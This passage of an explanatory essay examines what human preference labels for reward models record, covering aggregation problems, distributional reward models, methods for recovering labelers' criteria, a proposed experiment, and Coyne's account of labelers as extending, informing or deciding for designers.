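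This result depends on C being present, although C has no bearing on whether A is better than B. If the designers' model produced three near-copies of C, B's average would rise to 86% while A's stayed at 55%. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-duplicates at length, because language models often produce the same answer in many wordings.

Designers can get a different result by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, as Halpern and colleagues say many do. This ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, so A would come first. But in the two-response example, majority voting would turn A's 39% into a loss and discard the disagreement.

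The Borda count also does not reflect how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and -1 point to each of the other 80%. Its average value is 1.2 points, but it wins only 20% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average value, even with unlimited labels.

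A reward model's scores still rank responses by average value when hidden context shifts the value of every response by random amounts from the same distribution. Momentary lapses of judgment may shift values this way, but a guideline does not, because it raises the value of hedged responses and lowers the value of blunt ones.

### Giving each response a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and training minimizes

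loss = −log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A response whose value depends heavily on hidden context should get a large s.

One pair is not enough to estimate the spread, because A's 39% fits either a small gap with a small spread or a large gap with a large spread. A's other comparisons can distinguish these cases. If A easily beats most weak responses but still loses 30% of its comparisons with terrible ones that hedge, a wide spread explains its record better than a low mean does.

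The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some labels concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores (r²) for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. A second version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² was lowest for the combined labels, so the method detected the mixture without using information about which labels were which.

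However, the two versions give very different r² values for the same helpfulness labels, so a single r² doesn't measure how mixed a dataset is. Designers would need to compare it with the r² for data they know to be less mixed. Even then, a low r² could mean that labelers had different values, used different criteria or paid little attention.

Using the spread can also make a model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often a reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A standard reward model did so 52.4% of the time after training on helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on harmlessness labels and 25.1% after training on both. They then scored each response at the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalized responses with a wide spread. This reduced the 25.1% rate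 to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in the other, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

Such caution makes sense when one group of labels reflects danger. But in the business-plan example, it could penalize a response only because the guidelines conflict with the labelers' opinions, even if the guidelines are wrong.

### Reward models and users' preferences

Reward models may predict users' preferences less well when people disagree. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a widely used open reward model on 150 pairs of responses from six datasets. For prompts with several acceptable answers, such as which season is best, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with what the researchers call user preferences, compared with 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The average error was 26 percentage points for the first kind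 of prompt and 16 for the second. Whether the two responses were paraphrases of each other made almost no difference (0.63 against 0.64).

But the benchmark consists of predictions of others' judgments, not users' own preferences. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would choose each answer, and the researchers averaged their estimates. People may find it harder to guess what others want when a question has several good answers, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect reward model. The model and the three estimators agreed less on such prompts, but the study doesn't show which was wrong.

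As a remedy, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to separate the scores more widely where those judgments agreed. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and hardly changed on the others. The language model's judgments add another prediction to the labels.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) later analysed real choices from Community Alignment, a dataset that records who gave each label. Labelers differed most over formatting. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one difference from 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by up to 1.1% on AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The gain is small, but larger than one would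 expect if people disagreed only because they were choosing at random.

### Recovering criteria from labels

Some researchers try to infer the criteria behind labels from the labels themselves. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, starting with the labels and looking for principles that would reproduce them.

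A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the algorithm keeps those that agree with the labels more often than they disagree. Another model tests the final list by using it to label unseen pairs.

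Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human comparisons, so that the right principles would be the opposite of what language models usually favour. Their method needed only 65 pairs to find principles that raised GPT-4o's agreement with unseen reversed labels from 27% to 66%. The method can therefore find unexpected patterns, but a principle it recovers need not be anyone's opinion, because the researchers created these patterns by flipping the labels.

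Movva and colleagues instead convert the two responses in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network then describes each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model names the features after reading examples, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. Across seven datasets, predictions from these features had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model.

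This method has the advantage of separating what labelers reward from how the responses differ. If both responses in every pair hedge, the labels can't show whether labelers care about hedging.

### What a recovered criterion leaves open

Suppose one of these methods, applied to labels on business advice, returns the principle "prefer the response that addresses uncertainty". The same labels could come from labelers who value hedged advice, labelers who follow a guideline they think is silly, or labelers who expect their peers to like hedging. Any method that uses only the prompts, responses and labels must return the same principle in all three cases, because the data don't record why the labelers chose as they did.

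Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show labelers used the recovered principles, and that several lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well. Movva and colleagues say their features may not have caused the labelers' choices, but that a model can learn those features anyway.

The difficulty affects real comparisons between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points on Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. They describe this as a conflict between the preferences in the two datasets. But Anthropic asked some of its labelers specifically about harm, while Arena's voters choose the answer they like. The same person could vote against refusals on Arena and in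 favour of them under Anthropic's instructions, so the conflict may be partly due to differences between the questions rather than between the people.

A criterion can also misdescribe what labelers cared about. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the labelers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The labelers probably disliked the digression, but a reward model could learn to penalize the topic even when a user asks about it.

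Labelers' written reasons give some support to the recovered features. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features chosen at random. But Wu's experiment showed that people can write sensible reasons for choices they never made. The match may also arise partly because people mention whatever differs most visibly.

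Designers can sometimes use a recovered criterion without knowing where it came from. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena labels that favoured unsafe answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data chose the right answer on 46.2% of safety questions in a benchmark, up from 8.9%, without a measurable loss elsewhere. They did not need to know why people voted that way, because they would have rejected those labels whatever the reason.

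### What designers could record with each label

Designers could ask labelers for their reasons. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) stores each preference with a judgment of whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant, a description of any leak or omission, and a free-text rationale. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* asks people which features mattered as well as which item they preferred. If someone says she chose a mushroom for its color and shape, designers can infer that she may not care about its weight.

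*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) explains why this information is useful. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, but the choice fits equally well with a preference for names early in the alphabet. The paper's method shows people what a model has inferred from each choice and lets them confirm, remove or change it. In two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies, this feedback improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen.

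A labeler's reason for a choice may still not show whether she used her own judgment or applied a guideline. If a guideline favors responses that address uncertainty, a labeler who follows it against her own judgment can truthfully confirm that addressing uncertainty decided her choice.

Recording who gave each label makes it possible to study individuals. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new person's scores from a few of her labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) models each labeler with her own weights on a few basic reward functions that all labelers share. If two labelers worked under the same guideline and one gives hedging far more weight, the text of the guideline can't explain the difference. The two labelers may have different opinions, interpret the guideline differently or expect different answers from their peers.

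Ghafouri and colleagues found that labelers' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who gave inconsistent ratings. Designers therefore can't use these traits in place of labelers' individual records to screen for forced choices.

Repeating items can reveal a labeler who answers at random, but not one who consistently answers a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each of them could still label a repeated item the same way every time.

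Designers can directly identify when labels reflect guidelines by having people label the same pair under different instructions. Datasets such as *Omni-Reward* (2025) partly allow this because they keep the criterion with the label. Three doctoral students wrote criteria for each *Omni-Reward* prompt and labeled the responses according to them, producing 3,725 preferences. When a reward model receives the criterion as input, the criterion is no longer hidden context.

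### An experiment to separate the four readings

An experiment could vary several conditions at once and see which changes affect the labels. For each label, the researchers would decide four things at random:

- **Order:** whether A or B comes first on the screen.
- **Guideline:** whether the rule in force favours hedged or unhedged predictions. Everyone reads both versions, so neither version can persuade only one group.
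- **Comparison group:** whether the researchers will compare her label with those of a group that mostly chose A or a group that mostly chose B. Everyone sees both groups' results, and both groups worked without a guideline.
- **Error note:** whether a note points out a real mistake in A's figures. The comparison groups never saw this note.

They would also repeat some pairs without changing anything.

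| Kind of label | Swap the order | Reverse the guideline | Switch the comparison group | Add the error note | Repeat unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| own evaluation | same | same | same | may move to B | same |
| forced choice, by position | changes | same | same | same | same |
| forced choice, by coin flip | changes half the time | changes half the time | changes half the time | changes half the time | changes half the time |
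| prediction of the group's judgment | same | same | changes | same | same |
| guideline application | same | changes | same | same | same |

The size of each effect would help estimate how common each kind of label is. With the old shares from the start of this section, reversing the guideline would raise A's share from 39% to 69%, because 30% of labels are guideline applications. If predictors choose A 10% of the time when the comparison group disfavours it and 90% when the group favours it, switching to a group that favours A would raise its share from 39% to 55%. If labelers making forced choices always pick the first response, A would get 44% of labels when it came first and 34% when it came second.

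The remaining 40% of labels would stay the same under all three changes. They could be the labelers' own evaluations, or they could come from people who always mark the longer response. The error note distinguishes the two, because someone who looks only at length has no reason to react to it.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point effect of order, the researchers would need about 370 independent labels for each order. The same labels could test the other three conditions, because each label has a random setting for each of them.

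Mentioning a comparison group may lead some labelers to predict others' choices when they otherwise wouldn't, so some labelers shouldn't be told about one. Some labelers may also mark B only if the guideline and their peers both favour it. Their labels don't fit any single row of the table, but the experiment would detect this pattern because the guideline's effect would depend on the comparison group.

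### Whether only the model's behaviour matters

A designer might object that labelers' reasons for their choices don't matter if the trained model answers well, because users deal only with the model.

This is correct as long as the prompts, guidelines and users stay like those in the training data, because the reward model then only has to predict the same mixture of labels. But designers also need it to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people other than the labelers, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Some kinds of label carry over to these cases better than others.

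Suppose a user asks whether his chest pain can wait until Monday. A labeler who preferred blunt business advice because the founder's savings were at risk would presumably want the answer to tell him clearly to get help now. A guideline that favours addressing uncertainty might instead reward a list of possible causes, unless it made an exception for emergencies. Predictions of what people like would carry over only if people want the same tone from medical advice as from business advice. A habit of marking the longer answer applies to every prompt. Only the first labeler's labels reflect a concern about high stakes, and a reward model might not learn that concern even from them.

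Suppose the designers then reverse the guideline on hedging. In the original example, 30% of the labels are guideline applications, and all of them are now wrong. New labels would favour A 69% of the time, but the stored ones still favour it 39% of the time. The labels that record annotators' own evaluations are as informative as before.

A change in users matters most for labels that predict other people's choices. If labelers guessed what the general public would choose, their labels may be wrong for a service used only by experienced founders. Labels that record the labelers' own evaluations still apply if the new users want what the labelers wanted. Labels made by applying a guideline still follow it correctly when the users change, which is a problem if the guideline doesn't suit the new users.

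Testing the model's behaviour in each new setting is good practice, but tests of tone and judgment often rely on comparison labels too. When Movva and colleagues corrected the Arena votes that favoured unsafe answers, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' behaviour was the same in both rankings, so choosing between the rankings requires deciding what the votes should measure.

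## What the labels are meant to do: extend, inform or decide

What votes or labels should measure depends on how designers intend to use them. Coyne argues that labelers can have three roles, and that designers rarely say which one they intend. Labelers may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves, as representatives of the public.

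The labelers' role matters most when designers disagree with a label. Suppose that, of the two responses to the business plan, the designers prefer the warm, hedged Response B, but most labelers choose the blunt Response A. If the labelers' job is to extend the designers' judgments, they have made a mistake and the designers can overrule them. If their job is to inform the designers, their choice is a reason to reconsider, though the designers may have better reasons to still prefer B. If the labelers have the authority to decide, the designers have a reason to train on A even if they are still sure B is better.

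### What each role requires

Coyne works out how designers should choose labelers, word the question, check the labels and combine them in each case.

| Labelers' role | Choose people who... | Ask, for example... | Check the labels by... | Combine them by... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extend designers' judgments | tend to agree with the designers | "Which best fits company policy?" | gold labels or inter-annotator agreement | majority vote, usually |
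| evidence about a fact | know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | inter-annotator agreement | majority vote, usually |
| evidence about a community's views | represent the community or know it well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | neither of these | keeping the share who gave each answer |
| authority | form a random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | neither of these | a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

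Röttger and colleagues' distinction explains the last two rows: when labelers represent a divided public, disagreement between them isn't an error.

A majority vote suits factual questions because independent errors partly cancel out. If five labelers judge a factual claim independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if a common misconception leaves each labeler right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Designers therefore need labelers who know the subject.

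The reasons for wanting a varied group of labelers also depend on the labelers' role. Designers who only want to extend their own judgments have no reason to want variety, and Coyne expects their labelers to resemble them. For factual questions about harm, variety matters more than exact proportions, because people in different situations notice different harms. When the labels are meant to show a community's views or to carry authority, the group should usually match the population.

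### Which labels each role needs

Coyne's roles concern what designers may do with a label. He doesn't match them to the four readings of what a label records, but one can infer a match from each role's purpose.

Designers who want to extend their own judgment need labelers to apply the designers' guidelines or predict what the designers would choose. If they want evidence about a fact, they need labelers to evaluate it themselves. If they want evidence about a community, they can ask a representative sample of its members for their own evaluations, or ask people who know the community well to predict what its members would say. If they want labelers to have the authority to decide, they need labelers to judge for themselves, independently of the designers. A forced choice doesn't seem to serve any of these purposes.

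The labelers whom Stiennon and colleagues trained don't fit this scheme neatly if they adopted the researchers' standards as their own, as they may have. Their labels would then record their own evaluations and still extend the researchers' judgments, since extending only requires that a label match what the researchers would choose. But if the researchers later change their minds, labelers who were following a guideline will follow the new one, while labelers who were persuaded may keep applying the old standards.

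Authority is different, because it requires more than a label that matches the labeler's preference. Suppose a labeler on a public panel prefers B and marks it, but would have marked A if she had thought the designers wanted A. The designers have then in effect made the decision.

A panel member might also vote as she expects her neighbours would want. Elected politicians often do this, and few people think they lose authority by it. On a randomly chosen panel it adds a risk of error, because the panel already represents the neighbours if each member gives her own view. Suppose 70% of members prefer response B to response A. If they all predict the majority correctly, B wins under majority rule, as it would if they voted for their own preferences. If they misjudge the majority, they can choose A even though most of them prefer B.

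Even a forced choice can sometimes be an exercise of authority. Coyne notes that people with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, and a panel can do the same by picking one of two responses it finds equally good. That works for a single pair, but the reward model would also learn any habit that undecided members share, such as picking the longer response.

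### Combining the roles

Coyne thinks labelers can't both extend the designers' judgments and have authority of their own. If designers select labelers who agree with them, or override those who don't, the labelers lose the independence their authority depends on. Designers can still set limits, since even labelers with authority have to interpret "harmful" reasonably.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because when the designers' opinion of what is harmful differs from the facts, labelers can't follow both. Coyne allows an exception where the designers themselves aim to follow the facts or the community. If they want a model to avoid whatever a community finds insulting, labelers extend that wish by reporting what the community finds insulting. The designers should then choose labelers for their knowledge of the community rather than for sharing the designers' opinions.

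He finds authority and evidence easiest to combine. He cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries, whose verdicts bind people both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly selected.

### Three ways a project can go wrong

Coyne describes three failures that result from confusing the roles. The first, which he calls *self-defeat*, occurs when parts of a project work against each other. His example is InstructGPT, whose designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They gave a "soft" rejection to applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which fits that aim. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech for different groups, which treats labelers as sources of independent knowledge.

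This looks less inconsistent than Coyne suggests. If the designers wanted the model to avoid speech that different groups in fact find offensive, they had good reason to look for people who could recognize it, and that would fall under his own exception. The agreement test would then be the part that needed defending, since it could have removed people who recognized offences the designers had missed.

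*Fragmentation* occurs when the instructions don't tell labelers which role they have, so each picks her own. Coyne again cites InstructGPT, which told labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless." A labeler could take this to mean by company policy, her own standards or her community's. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain why agreement between labelers is often low. Röttger and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Labelers agreed with each other much more when they had detailed guidelines than when they had a short definition, though vague criteria could have produced that result even if everyone understood their role.

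*Misattribution* occurs when designers publicly describe a project differently from how they ran it. Coyne doesn't name a project whose main fault is this one, but a company could, for example, remove everyone who disagreed with its researchers and then say that members of the public decided how its model behaves. The company would appear to share responsibility for the results while keeping nearly all the control. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that outsiders can't measure whether a model's behaviour matches the specification its labelers received, because industrial work is closed.

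### Do published projects fit Coyne's classification?

Coyne sorts published projects mainly by how their designers describe them. InstructGPT and the two earlier OpenAI summarization projects fit the extension role well, because the researchers said they wanted the labels to match their own judgments and checked labelers against those judgments.

He classes the labels in Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, partly because the designers let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. That freedom alone doesn't show which role the labelers had, since it would also suit labelers with authority to settle what counts as harmful. The designers said they gave it because they wanted to evaluate their training techniques, not to define these words, so they may not have needed labelers to be right about harm or to represent anyone.

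Coyne's better evidence is that the designers hoped varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. They also chose labelers for the sophistication of their conversations and didn't filter them by agreement. But Bai and colleagues report that the high-priority tasks regularly went to a small group of around 30 workers. In a typical week, 80% to 85% of that group's comparisons came from workers on Mechanical Turk, who were paid per task, which encouraged quicker conversations. Such a group can provide evidence about particular responses, but it is a poor sample of a community. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) describes a similar concentration elsewhere in the field, including a 2021 project in which five people supplied half of the feedback.

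Coyne also sees signs that this project defeats its own purpose, because the designers kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases and so mixed their own judgments with the labelers'. How much this matters depends on whether the messages included advice on which response to choose, which would influence labelers' views of harm. Bai and colleagues say that workers used their daily contact to report bugs and performance problems, which wouldn't have that effect.

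Coyne's treatment of Sparrow is harder to defend. He classifies it under evidence because labelers reported whether the model had broken rules, which sounds like a factual matter. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules. Coyne says that choosing fairly specific principles for Constitutional AI draws on the extension role, because the principles encode some of the designers' preferences. Sparrow's 23 rules were similarly specific. It seems more accurate to say that the labelers provided evidence about violations and thereby extended the researchers' earlier decision about what to forbid.

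### Dividing the work by question

Coyne's main recommendation is that designers separate the qualities they want in a model and give labelers the role that suits each one, rather than use one labeling process for all of them. "Helpfulness" itself covers several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, which may need different labelers.

To choose a role, designers should first ask what settles the question. If facts settle it, or a community's beliefs do, they need evidence. If neither does and reasonable people persistently disagree, they can extend their own judgment or give labelers authority. Coyne applies this to four examples:

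| Question | Recommended role | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | there is no correct tone, and the company has a stake in its product's style |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | authority | refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | evidence about community views | community standards determine what is offensive |
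| Is its judgment about a medication dose correct? | evidence about a fact | there is a factual answer, and designers know no better than labelers |

Two of these need more care than the table suggests. A random labeler knows no more about doses than the designers do, so the last question calls for pharmacists or doctors. The election example contains two questions. Who won is a matter of fact that a panel's vote can't change, but a panel might have authority over whether the model should discuss it. Coyne's advice to separate dimensions would keep these questions apart.

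Coyne adds considerations for cases where more than one role is possible. A company's ownership of its product and interest in its reputation favour extension, especially for style. So does the wish to keep someone clearly responsible for harm, because the other two roles give developers grounds for not interfering with labelers' judgments. Democratic legitimacy favours authority when the decision greatly affects the public. These considerations can conflict, and he doesn't give a formula for weighing them.

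Dividing the work also means that the designers have to combine the results. Suppose 80% of expert labelers say Response A's forecast is more accurate, and 70% of the labelers who judge style prefer B's tone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A leads by 1.39 in log-odds on accuracy, and B leads by 0.85 on tone. If the designers take a weighted average, A wins when accuracy has more than about 38% of the weight and B wins otherwise, but neither group of labelers has said what the weight should be.

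Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, and that designers can ask his question again about the weights, which they could set themselves, base on evidence about the right ones, or leave to representatives. This is a fair reply, since separate labels at least make the weighting visible. But unless the designers also hand over the choice of weights, they keep a great deal of control over the model, even though other people have judged its individual qualities.

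### Juries, public principles and negotiated standards

Several proposals try to give people outside the company more say. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents one for software that detects toxic comments. Its dataset contains ratings by 17,280 people of 107,620 comments, with five ratings per comment on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. A model learned to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment. The person deploying the software chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and uses the median of the 100 averages.

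The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse the choices of 16. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to be on comments that the original labelers had disagreed about.

Coyne cites jury learning as a clear case of authority, because it makes designers choose whose views count. But the juries don't meet his own conditions very well, because the moderator chooses the jurors, who need not be a random or representative sample. Seven of the 16 moderators said they considered which groups had relevant experience or knowledge, which is a reason to trust those groups as sources of evidence. Six said they considered whether a group was marginalized or had suffered historical harms, which is closer to a claim about who deserves a say.

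The jurors also never see the comment they are said to judge. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses similar projects, in which language models represent people by predicting their views on new policy options. A good prediction is evidence of how someone would vote, but that person hasn't voted and has had no chance to object to the question or change her mind after hearing an argument. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms could use juries to evade blame, and they want organizations to publish who is on their juries so that people can challenge the choice.

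*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes a method that selects or weights human feedback to match demographic targets before training. This meets the condition that labelers represent the population, but their labels still aren't independent if the designers tell everyone which response to favour.

Another approach is to let the public write the principles and have a model apply them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults who were familiar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed some statements, including duplicate, offensive and irrelevant ones, which left 275. They then reworded the most widely supported ones as instructions for choosing between two responses.

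*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of majority rule, but the actual rule was stricter. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group has the support of 90% of participants but scores only 0.70 and fails. This gives considerable protection to the smaller group, but not to a minority spread across both groups.

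The researchers still made important decisions. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's principles, and they set the cutoff so that the public list would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's. They also used the same human helpfulness labels for the public model and for a comparison model trained on Anthropic's principles, so participants had no say in that part of the training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. Participants could decide that a model should be both honest and kind without deciding which matters more when it responds to a founder's bad plan.

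The public model showed less social bias than the comparison model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far such models follow any specific principle. If a model doesn't follow its principles, the people who decided them may have had little authority over how it behaves.

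Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate the standards for its particular role. Labels would then provide information about those standards. They don't think every label should count equally. For judgments about harm, designers might choose labelers from the people most exposed to it, because those people have a stronger claim or because they know more about it. For copied stories, designers might give copyright holders a veto even if most users wanted the copies.

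The proposal is less demanding than ranking everyone's preferences, because people who want different things can still agree on limits. Where a system has little effect on others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost if each party uses its own system. Where people have not reached an agreement, they suggest training on norms that people would agree to. This reduces the negotiation needed, but someone has to work out what those norms are, and in practice that would often be the designers.

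| Proposal | Who decides | What they decide | Who applies it to a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| jury learning | whoever deploys the classifier | which people's views count | a model that predicts their ratings |
| Collective Constitutional AI | a public sample, within the researchers' procedure | general principles | a model that compares responses |
| negotiated standards | the affected parties | standards for one role | labelers or a model |

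In the last two cases, applying guidelines can serve public authority. A labeler who follows a rule she dislikes may be carrying out a decision made by people with a right to make it, even though she isn't deciding anything herself. How much of the decision those people made depends on how much the rule leaves open.

### Can paid labelers have authority?

One objection is that labelers have no more authority over the company than a temporary clerk does, because designers hire them, write their instructions and can replace them.

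Coyne replies that an organization with authority can delegate some of it. Governments create agencies that work at arm's length from them, and even agencies that supervise them. A company could likewise choose the question and the rule for combining labels, then not interfere with the results. Authority would belong to a representative group, and the company would have to consent to it, usually through the way it sets up the labelers' role. Coyne doesn't claim that a single labeler has authority just because she has the job.

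The designers' power to remove a labeler because of how she votes would undermine her authority. Pay and instructions don't undermine it by themselves. Jurors and legislators are paid, and a judge can instruct a jury on the law without telling it which verdict to reach. Being replaceable doesn't undermine her authority either, if her replacement is drawn at random.

The projects that Coyne classifies under extension used that power. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly for agreement with the researchers, and Stiennon and colleagues fired the labelers who performed worst by standards that included agreement. So his reply shows that designers could create a labeling panel with authority, but it doesn't show that ordinary labelers have any. To create such a panel, designers would at least have to choose members by lot, protect them from dismissal for their opinions, and decide in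 advance how to combine their votes.

They would also have to accept results they dislike, and the comparison with government agencies is weakest here. The law can make it difficult for a government to overrule or abolish an independent agency, but a company can withdraw its consent to a panel's authority after the first unwelcome vote, unless a contract or a regulator prevents it.
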